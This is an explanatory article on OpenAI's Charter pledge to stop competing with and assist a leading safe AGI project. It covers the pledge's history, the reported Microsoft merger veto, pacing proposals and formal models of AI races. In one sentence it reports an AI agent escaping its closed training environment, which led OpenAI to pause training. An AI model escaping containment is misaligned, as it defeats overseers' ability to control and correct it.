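# Stop-and-assist pledges and merging behind a single leading AI project

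## What is a stop-and-assist pledge?

A stop-and-assist pledge is a promise by an artificial intelligence (AI) developer to stop competing with a rival that is close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) and start helping it. Some people call it "merge and assist". The known example comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which made the promise in its 2018 Charter, a short public statement of the principles it intended to follow.

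In its three-sentence pledge, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore committed that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

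These sentences appear under "Long-term safety", the second of the Charter's four headings, right after a commitment to do safety research and spread it among other developers. Under the next heading, "Technical leadership", OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because advocacy for safety and good policy would not be enough. The pledge is compatible with that aim because it covers the case where OpenAI has failed to stay in front and someone else is ahead. The preamble also allowed for this case, since it counted OpenAI's mission as fulfilled if its work helped others build AGI that benefits all of humanity.

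OpenAI has never invoked the pledge, and it is less clear whether the company still stands behind it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published new principles in April 2026, and *Our principles* (2026) does not include the pledge. The closest it comes is to say that OpenAI expects to need at times to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before it goes further. Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That may be right, but the pledge was still on OpenAI's website in a copy from June 2026, in the same words as AGORA's *OpenAI Charter*, an archived plain-text copy. In October 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of an internal meeting, Altman told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind, which makes it seem unlikely that the company was about to stand aside for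 a competitor.

### AGI and the other terms

The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this definition without being conscious or resembling a human mind, and even if people were still better at a minority of jobs. Excelling at single tasks would not be enough, because the definition also requires autonomy across most of the economy's work.

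A *frontier developer* is a company or project building the most capable AI models of its time. The *leading project* is the frontier developer closest to AGI, and so the one that others would join or assist. The *trigger* is the condition that obliges a developer to act on its pledge. OpenAI gave its "better-than-even chance" as an example of a trigger, not a fixed rule, writing only that a typical condition "might be" of that kind.

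### Why a race could make developers careless

A developer can spend weeks testing a new model before release, and can hold the model back if the results are bad. Meanwhile, a rival that tests less may pull ahead and take customers, investors and researchers with it. A developer that would like everyone to be careful may therefore still cut its own testing, because it thinks its caution does little good if a careless company gets to AGI first. Its rivals reason the same way, and they can all end up doing less safety work than any of them wanted. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory, in which each player does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. A safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI, quoted by Lawfare, said that even if one lab wants to act responsibly, "others can still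 cut corners to catch up".

Some evidence, most of it circumstantial, suggests that this is happening. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on keeping advanced AI under control, complained when he left in May 2024 that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, found in July 2026 that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. Neither observation proves that competition was the cause, since a company can lose interest in safety for other reasons. Companies also sometimes slow down despite the pressure. OpenAI has written that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped the closed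 environment in which it was being trained (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

### From leaving the field to a full merger

OpenAI's Charter does not define "stop competing" or "assisting". The terms could cover anything from quietly withdrawing from the competition to the end of OpenAI as a separate company.

| Arrangement | What OpenAI would do | Would it stop competing? | What the leading project would gain |
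|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the field | End its own work toward AGI | Yes | One rival fewer, but no direct help |
| Sharing safety research | Hand over methods, tools and test results | No | Better safeguards |
| Lending computing power or staff | Put chips or researchers at the project's disposal | In part: it cannot use what it has lent | More capacity, for safety work or for speed |
| Licensing models | Let the project use or build on OpenAI's models | Not necessarily | A stronger starting point |
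| Joint venture | Build AGI in a company that both own | Yes on AGI, perhaps not on other products | Pooled money, people and chips |
| Full merger | Combine with the project in one company | Yes | Everything OpenAI has |

Read strictly, the pledge requires a company both to stop competing and to assist, so quitting without helping would keep only half of the promise, as would sharing safety research while still racing. To keep both halves, a company would probably have to at least stop training more capable models and hand over any useful safety work. OpenAI would not obviously have to close its business. It could keep selling a chatbot built on its existing models, because the pledge addresses a concern about the last stretch of AGI development, not the market for AI products.

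OpenAI once summarized the clause narrowly in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, as "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them". OpenAI promised help with safety, but nothing in this summary commits it to supplying chips, researchers or models, which would make the leading project faster as well as safer.

Rivals can also cooperate in ways that fall far short of the pledge. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, nearly agreed to test each other's systems, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Under such a deal, each company learns about some of its own weaknesses, and both keep competing.

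In November 2023, days after dismissing Altman, OpenAI's board approached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about taking Altman's job and merging the two companies. Amodei turned down both proposals, according to *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, which cites Reuters. Altman soon returned to OpenAI, and in October 2026 he described to employees three proposals that the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports. In one of them, the largest developers would merge into a single body, or do all their research through it, and that body would supply new models to cooperating countries. 新智元 connected this plan with the Charter's pledge, but the two are only partly similar. The pledge has OpenAI join or help a project that is already ahead, while the plan would combine the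 big developers regardless of who is ahead and give governments the results.

These arrangements also differ in how easily OpenAI could leave them. Lent researchers can return and a license can expire, but two companies that have merged their staff, code and computers will struggle to separate. A merger might also conflict with another part of the Charter. Under the Charter's first heading, OpenAI promised to avoid enabling uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and a single company holding the talent and chips of two frontier developers would at least raise that concern. The Charter therefore gives OpenAI a reason to prefer a looser form of help.

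### Standing down is different from pacing

Much of the discussion in 2026 has been about *pacing*, the usual name for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, while the developers remain separate. Under a stop-and-assist pledge, one developer stops competing and helps the leading project, which can continue, possibly faster than before. Pacing, unlike a stop-and-assist pledge, slows every developer and, if it works evenly, keeps the gaps between them the same. OpenAI's pledge depends on how close a rival is to AGI, whereas a pacing agreement would normally depend on how dangerous the models have become and how good the safeguards are, whoever built them.

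The idea gathered support quickly. In July 2026 more than 1,200 AI workers asked for Washington's help with a slowdown plan, according to Fortune's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They worked for competing companies, which could slow down together without merging. Altman had reached a similar view after a security breach involving OpenAI's technology. Axios reported that he told a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", so that society would have time to "harden" against new capabilities. In September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that warned of a commercial "race to the bottom" and proposed a three-part plan for regulating the industry. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably. Karpf agreed with Amodei about the race but objected to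 letting the industry regulate itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning at the time.

That objection has some merit, because a slowdown that preserves everyone's position suits the leader best. Under a stop-and-assist pledge, by contrast, the developer that is behind gives up its chance of taking the lead, while the leader gives up nothing.

OpenAI's most detailed pacing proposal came on November 30, 2026, in the post *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked AI developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may become relative to people. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards. They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. Constantin noted that they did not propose a first limit,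 name anyone to check compliance or say what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. They also credited commercial competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. That argument fits pacing, which keeps the competitors in place, much better than it fits a promise to stop competing.

Pacing has its own practical problems. Every developer has to believe that the others are slowing down, whereas a company can stand down without waiting for the others. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have been working toward a shared standards body, which they expect to launch in late 2026 or early 2027, but 虎嗅网 reported that they disagreed over whether it should test models itself or leave testing to third parties. Agreements among competitors can also violate antitrust law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), which cites OpenAI's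 pledge, treats the fear of antitrust liability as a real obstacle to joint safety work. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow AI down.

### Who made the promise, and has anyone else?

OpenAI was a simpler organization when it wrote the Charter in 2018 than it is now. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since October 2025 the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must advance a stated mission and consider interests besides those of its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints the whole board of the PBC and can replace its directors at any time. But it held only 26% of the shares when the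 new structure took effect. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. So about three-quarters of the company belonged to people and firms that could lose a great deal if OpenAI stopped competing, and none of those stakes existed when OpenAI made the promise.

OpenAI's main American rivals in late 2026 are Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta, and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, formerly xAI). The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, and Z.ai.

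None of them appears to have published a comparable pledge, though the evidence is thin for some. The Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) covers eight developers and records an "assist clause" only for OpenAI. But its entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud contain little more than the words "for-profit company", so they could easily have left out a pledge. The absence is stronger evidence in Anthropic's case because the institute described that company's governance at length. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five members have no financial stake in the company and gradually gain the power to choose most of its board. This arrangement determines who controls Anthropic but does not commit the company to stand aside for a competitor.

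Anthropic's closest public commitment is a deadline to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI research and development. 虎嗅网 reported that Anthropic set the deadline in October 2026, for January 15, 2027. If Anthropic or Google came close to AGI first, people could cite OpenAI's Charter and ask OpenAI to stop, but as far as the public record shows, no rival has promised to do the same if OpenAI came close first.

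## Why did OpenAI make the promise?

OpenAI's founders started it partly because they did not want Google to build AGI first. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers and give the technology to the world through a nonprofit. The email is in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong that draws mainly on Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

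Musk was more alarmed than Altman. In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, he wrote that Google's AI lab DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be "really bad news" if it won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He feared that AGI would be dangerous, and also that a safe AGI would end up in the wrong hands.

Greg Brockman, another founder, sounded less combative. In November 2015 he told Musk he hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and turn the conversation toward "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". This is close in spirit to the later pledge. But Brockman added in parentheses that he thought this was the best way to make OpenAI a leading research institution, so the founders expected from the beginning that their good intentions would help them compete.

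### From many AIs to one roof

OpenAI's early plan was to distribute AI widely. Altman wrote in June 2015 that a "distributed version of the future" seemed the safest. In March 2016 Brockman suggested in a draft answer for *Wired* that many agents of similar ability could "keep any one bad actor in check". A month later Musk gave the same reason for founding OpenAI, saying that no single company or person should control the technology.

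The pledge fits this plan badly. If OpenAI had stopped competing, there would have been one fewer independent project, and the leading project would have had OpenAI's help.

The founders' thinking had begun to shift by January 2016, after someone sent Musk an essay arguing that open AI research could be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, replied that if AI could improve itself very suddenly and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. He concluded, and Musk agreed ("Yup"), that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI, and that "open" should mean that everyone benefits from AI once it exists.

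In July 2017 Brockman sketched a future in which OpenAI would go from a nonprofit to a for-profit company to a "Government project (when: ??)". He expanded on this a year later, telling a congressional committee (*Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*) that AI projects were competing for talent and prestige but would need "the ability to come together under one roof in some form" before anyone built AGI, ideally with governments involved. By then the founders were talking more about distributing AGI's benefits, the first heading of the Charter, than about having many projects build it.

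### Writing the Charter

Brockman said in a 2019 interview that OpenAI spent about a year on the Charter, and employees argued over it along the way. Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, was among those who wanted a "merge and assist" clause, according to Tech Brew's summary of his notes from the time.

OpenAI spent much of 2017 worrying about money and time. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), the company recalled realizing early that year that AGI would require billions of dollars a year, far more than anyone thought a nonprofit could raise. In July, Sutskever predicted that in as little as four years an overnight experiment might use enough computing power to produce AGI, given the right algorithm. He thought the algorithm would take another two to four years to find. To someone with that timetable, a promise that might take effect when a rival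 was two years from AGI could plausibly matter within a few years.

The founders were also fighting over who would control AGI. OpenAI published some of the correspondence in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024). In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that his terms for a for-profit company could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create such a dictatorship, and they thought it would be foolish to build a structure that let Musk create one.

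On January 31, 2018, Musk, who was pressing for OpenAI to join his car company, Tesla, warned that OpenAI was heading for "certain failure relative to Google". Brockman's reply that evening comes close to the pledge. He called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and listed what OpenAI had to do to keep it, including putting more effort into safety, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He wrote that OpenAI also needed to communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, adapting a Cold War slogan about preferring communist rule to nuclear war. He explained that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race".

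This is good evidence of why OpenAI would stop competing, and it dates from two months before the Charter. It is weaker evidence of why OpenAI would assist another project, since Brockman did not propose helping whoever was ahead.

Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter on April 2, 2018. The draft had the same four headings as the final version, but its definition of AGI mentioned "creative" work, and OpenAI later dropped the word "creative". Musk, who had left the board in February, replied "Sounds fine" 51 minutes later. OpenAI published the Charter that month, and on April 18 its communications director, Jack Clark, presented it to a House subcommittee. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018) says the Charter "governs" how OpenAI approached its mission and the wider community.

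### What the pledge was for

The main reason OpenAI gave in the pledge was that it feared a race late in AGI's development would leave no time for safety. Brockman repeated this to Congress. He testified that nobody knew how hard it would be to make AGI act on its operators' values, so any project should leave enough time to get safety right and take steps "well in advance" to avoid an "uncoordinated race". He gave the pledge as an example of such a step.

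In the 2019 interview he said that OpenAI would respond to such a race by helping the team in front instead of trying to leapfrog it. Brockman did not think one company's restraint would be enough, though, and wanted every serious AGI developer to make a similar commitment. (Whether standing down makes a race safer even in theory is a separate question, which researchers have studied with formal models.)

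The pledge also followed from how OpenAI had defined success. Brockman said in the same interview that the mission was for AGI to go well for humanity, and that OpenAI did not have to be the one to build it. Because the Charter counts someone else's success as fulfilling the mission, OpenAI's leaders could present standing down as doing their job. If OpenAI had existed to build AGI itself, they would have been abandoning its purpose by standing down, and employees and donors could fairly have complained.

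This generosity may not have extended far to Google. DeepMind was the obvious candidate to build AGI first, yet only months before the Charter appeared, Brockman and Sutskever had written that DeepMind's head might become an AGI dictator. They could easily have concluded that a DeepMind project was not "value-aligned", in which case the pledge would not have applied. But the two labs were not enemies. OpenAI had worked with DeepMind on systems that learn people's preferences, and Brockman urged value-aligned projects to treat each other as being in "friendly competition".

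A third purpose may have been to reassure recruits and rivals, though this is easier to infer than to document. The founders saw their reputation as an advantage in hiring. When DeepMind was preparing counteroffers for OpenAI's first researchers in December 2015, Altman told Musk that the team felt great and was saying that DeepMind did not have "'do the right thing' on their side". In January 2018 Brockman reported that OpenAI was losing candidates "pretty much only" over pay. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argued in *OpenAI #16* (2026) that the company relied from the start on employees' belief that it was an especially noble place to work. A public promise to put safety before winning would have strengthened that belief, but none of these people were talking about the pledge.

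OpenAI may also have made the promise to influence its rivals. In a January 2018 email, Brockman hoped that OpenAI would keep "the other actors honest and open via leading by example". Clark told Congress that shared ethical norms could change how developers behave without hard laws, and could later become "templates for law". A promise to stand aside fits that strategy well, though Clark was arguing for norms in general.

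Some critics doubt that OpenAI was well placed to offer a remedy for racing. The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* points out that DeepMind once had a comfortable lead, and argues that OpenAI promoted competition. On this view, the pledge was meant to limit a danger that OpenAI had helped create. A commenter on the LessWrong compilation argued that we should expect little sincere interest from ambitious founders such as Musk and Altman in joining someone else's project to improve it.

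That comment is a guess about character, and Altman's first email suggests a simpler explanation. He believed AI was coming regardless and did not want Google to be in charge of it. The essay's charge is harder to answer, because Musk wanted a serious competitor to Google and, according to OpenAI, still said one was needed when he left.

### Was the idea Bostrom's?

The idea of joining forces on AGI predates OpenAI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how projects that fear being overtaken might spend less on safety. He argued that collaboration would reduce the haste, allow more safety work, lower the risk of conflict and make it easier to share the benefits. He also proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. The Charter clearly resembles Bostrom's argument in its concern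 about a race and its mission to benefit everyone.

The founders very likely knew the argument. A commenter on *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman* wrote that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence* and had each met Bostrom at least once in 2015. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a writer who interviewed Amodei in 2019 and described his safety project at OpenAI as in line with what Bostrom had suggested. That project, which began in 2017, trained AI systems on human preferences and had nothing to do with standing down for a rival.

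There is decent evidence that Bostrom influenced people at OpenAI, but it does not show that anyone got the idea for the pledge from him. OpenAI credited nobody for the idea in its Charter, and Brockman did not mention Bostrom when he explained the pledge to Congress. People at OpenAI could also have reached the idea on their own, because "don't race, help the leader" is a fairly natural thought for people who are behind and believe that a race could kill everyone.

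### Staying at the cutting edge

The pledge is formally compatible with the Charter's commitment to stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, but most of what OpenAI had to do to stay there would also intensify the race.

In July 2017 Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, listed what it needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI". It had to have the best AI results every year, expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". In the same January 2018 email in which he rejected a down-to-the-wire race, Brockman, another founder, called for custom AI hardware, a massive data center and growth from 100 employees at the end of 2018 to 900 at the end of 2020. Plans like these give competitors a reason to speed up. They also require investors, who will expect OpenAI to keep going.

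Growth on this scale could also have made the pledge worth more, because a developer with strong researchers and a lot of computing power would have more to offer a leading project than a group that only wrote about safety. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk in January 2018 that if OpenAI could not seriously compete but kept publishing its research, it might be "making things worse" by helping Google for free.

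Brockman seems to have recognized the tension. When he told Congress which parts of the Charter captured OpenAI's views on "safe and responsible AGI development", he named three of the four headings and left out "Technical leadership". In the 2019 interview, he said the Charter had almost two paths within it. OpenAI was mainly trying to build AGI itself, which took a startup's determination to outdo everyone else, but it was also supposed to be content if someone else succeeded. He called this the core tension in designing both OpenAI's strategy and its new for-profit arm, and thought it would be wrong to commit entirely to either path.

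### Microsoft's power to block a merger

That for-profit arm soon put the pledge under strain. In March 2019 Altman sent Musk a draft announcement of OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. In the draft, OpenAI restated the pledge as a willingness to merge with another organization that shared its values, even if OpenAI's investors then received less money or none. This was stronger than the Charter, which promises assistance and does not use the word "merge". Every investor and employee would also sign an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, whatever the consequences for them. Altman mentioned in the same email that OpenAI was discussing a multi-billion-dollar investment.

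OpenAI announced a deal with Microsoft on July 22, 2019. The company explained that its work needed a lot of capital for computing power, and that it would rather license some of its technology through Microsoft than build its own product (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Nearly seven years later, *The New Yorker* reported that the deal had weakened the pledge before it was signed. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) dates the investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, to April 6, 2026. Tech Brew reports that the investigation's evidence included more than 200 pages of notes Amodei took while at OpenAI, and attributes the story of the clause to those notes.

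In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands during the negotiations, with keeping the merge-and-assist clause first, and Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered that someone had added a provision letting Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. When he confronted Altman, Altman denied that the provision existed. Amodei pointed to the text and read it aloud, and finally made another colleague confirm it to Altman.

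Altman told the magazine that he did not remember the confrontation. In the quoted passage, he neither confirms nor disputes that Microsoft received the veto. Amodei's notes from the time are better evidence than Altman's memory seven years later, but they are one participant's account, and Amodei now runs one of OpenAI's main rivals. Neither Mowshowitz nor Tech Brew quotes the contract, which would settle the question of the veto.

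If Amodei's account is right, Microsoft could have stopped OpenAI from merging with the leading project, which would have been the fullest way to keep its promise. The veto would not necessarily have prevented OpenAI from ending its own AGI work, sharing safety research or lending staff, so Amodei's "eighty per cent" may overstate the legal effect. The figure also shows how much of the Charter's value he thought lay in this one commitment. OpenAI's draft plan in March was to have investors accept that they might get nothing if it merged for safety's sake. The veto Amodei describes, given to its largest prospective investor three months later, would be hard to reconcile with that plan. Microsoft's rights have changed since then. Amodei left in 2020 with his sister Daniela and other colleagues to found Anthropic, which is now one of the companies that OpenAI might be called on to assist.

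## Does a race become safer when a rival stands down?

Brockman justified the pledge by arguing that a developer can make a late race safer by helping the leading team instead of trying to overtake it. Several researchers have built mathematical models of AI races that can test this idea. The models are simple and their percentages are not forecasts, but they show what the argument has to assume. On the whole, they support Brockman if the leader is hurrying because of its rivals, but standing down does much less if the leader would want AGI soon even without them.

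### How a narrow lead makes a team careless

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

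Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e ("enmity") is how much the team minds a rival succeeding. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. The runner-up can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to it because the leader succeeds with probability s. Or it can cut its own precautions until it just overtakes the leader. That requires going slightly more than D below the leader's level of safety, so winning is worth about s − D. The runner-up does better by undercutting if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. A leader that wants to stay in front therefore keeps its safety at or below D/e. Going lower would add risk and gain nothing, so it chooses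 D/e or 1, whichever is smaller.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, a leader that set its safety at 0.5 would be undercut, because the runner-up would get 0.3 by undercutting and only 0.1 by letting the leader win. The leader has to lower its safety to D/e = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. With enmity of 0.2, D/e is 1 and the leader can take every precaution. The lead and the technology are the same in both cases, so the danger disappears only because the runner-up minds losing less.

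### A believed pledge works like low enmity

When OpenAI wrote that someone else's success could fulfill its mission, it was claiming, in the model's terms, to have low enmity (e). This claim affects the leader's safety only if the leader believes it, because the leader chooses its safety level based on how it expects the runner-up to react. If OpenAI's enmity is really 0.2 but the leader thinks it is 0.8, the leader will still choose a safety level of 0.25, so a public promise that people believe can do more good than a private intention.

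A binding promise could have the same effect without any goodwill. If a runner-up hates losing but cannot undercut the leader on safety, the leader is as free to be careful as it would be with a friendly runner-up.

But the pledge covers only a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project. OpenAI's enmity could stay high toward a developer it distrusts, as Brockman and Sutskever distrusted DeepMind in 2017. A leader unsure whether it qualifies would have to cut corners as if there were no pledge.

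### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also looked at what happens when teams know less about each other. They assumed that each team draws its capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
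|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When capabilities are public, this is because the top two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than two teams on their own. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, which occurs when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Extra teams can then make the race safer, because only weak teams gamble and the best of many teams is seldom weak. They concluded that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage groups to merge.

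More surprisingly, "Racing to the Precipice" finds that a race is safest when teams know nothing about one another's capability or their own. This is a problem for a stop-and-assist pledge, since OpenAI cannot stand down for the leader without knowing who the leader is and how close it is to building AGI. But at the lower enmity level in the table, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. A pledge that lowers enmity would therefore also make the information it depends on less dangerous.

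The result about information may not be very robust. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) pointed out that any lead, however small, guarantees victory in the original model. When they added luck, public knowledge was often safer than private knowledge, because developers who learn that they are far apart compete less. Higher enmity still made the race riskier.

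They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the overall risk depended on the losers' precautions, the more dangerous the race became, partly because trailing developers cut more corners. This gives a trailing developer another reason to stand down, since it would no longer be a source of danger.

### Being careful when others might not be

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued more broadly that safety may be a collective action problem, a category that includes the prisoner's dilemma.

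Suppose a company thinks that its rival will be careful with probability p. The company gets a if both are careful, b if only it is careful, c if only the rival is careful, and d if neither is. Being careful pays if pa + (1 − p)b is greater than pc + (1 − p)d. Askell and colleagues drew five conditions for cooperation from this:

- **High trust:** the company thinks its rival is likely to be careful (a high p).
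- **Shared upside:** both gain a lot if both are careful (a high a).
- **Low exposure:** being the only careful one costs little (b is not too low).
- **Low advantage:** there is little to gain by exploiting a careful rival (a low c).
- **Shared downside:** both lose a lot if neither is careful (a low d).

As a made-up example, let a = 3, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 1. Cutting corners is then the better choice whatever the rival does. If c falls to 2, being careful is better when p is above one-half. If b also rises to 0.5, p only has to be above one-third.

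Askell and colleagues thought that a close race would make the problem worse, because a company that cuts corners is then more likely to get ahead. They quoted OpenAI's pledge as a step a company could take to counter this. In their terms, the pledge mainly lowers the leader's exposure, since a careful leader no longer has to fear that OpenAI will overtake it.

They also warned against confusing cooperation with an end to competition. Companies can agree on a level of safety and still compete in research, so this argument supports shared standards or pacing at least as well as it supports standing down.

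Standing down is more useful near the end of a race. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating the next time, which helps keep them honest. But Askell and colleagues noted that very rapid AI progress would be more like a game played once. If AGI gives the winner a decisive advantage, there may be no next time. However, they also thought that AI development might be a race with no finish line. In that case, OpenAI could stand down for one system and face the same decision again with the next.

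### When the leader waits for the follower

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g, less than 1.

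There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives if it has not happened yet. The hazard stays the same or rises as the more capable firm gets further above the threshold. Disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and fall as its rival's capability grows, at a smaller rate β.

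The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give a race starting at the threshold the same value as it has under the actual hazard. Fudenberg and Koh found three regions. The right-hand column uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle into | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
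| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 1 |

In the middle region both firms would prefer to pace, but they can get stuck racing. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which one firm has a small lead over a rival that races no matter what. The leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 if it races from the start, so it races. Faster progress on safety, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain.

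When the firms do pace themselves, they do the opposite of stop-and-assist. The follower races to catch up, and the leader waits if it is not too far above the safety threshold. Once they are level, the two advance together at the speed of safety progress. This makes sense because the risk depends only on the more capable firm, so a follower that races while behind earns more without adding danger. The leader gives up its lead in return for a partner that will also hold back.

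A follower that stopped for good could make the race more dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold and firms discount the future at a rate of 3. Two active firms can sustain pacing because each knows that if it cheats, the other will race. A leader whose rival has stopped faces no such threat. Racing alone is worth about 0.53 times its current profit and pacing alone is worth 0.50, so it races. A lone leader holds back only if the hazard is above the higher of the two cutoffs. OpenAI could keep some of the threat by reserving the right to start again, but a developer that has lent out its chips and researchers could not restart quickly.

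This objection applies more to stopping than to assisting. If OpenAI's researchers helped to speed up safety work, g would rise. At g = 0.6, the higher cutoff falls to 0.8 and the lone leader prefers pacing, which is worth about 0.56. Help with capabilities would have the opposite effect if it raised the leader's top speed.

### Why is the leader in a hurry?

An earlier model, in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), is closer to the pledge because a firm that stops can never start again. A firm left on its own keeps going until the extra profit no longer justifies the extra risk, so the technology advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it. In one example, a monopolist stops at 0.511 on the paper's scale of technology, and competition takes it to 0.588 at most. If one firm had stood down at the beginning, the technology would have stopped at a level at most about 13% lower.

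In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader becomes perfectly safe once it has no rival to fear, because it loses nothing by waiting, whereas the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model gives up profit whenever it waits. A rival's standing down therefore works well if the leader is hurrying mainly because of the rivalry, but rather badly if it wants the profits.

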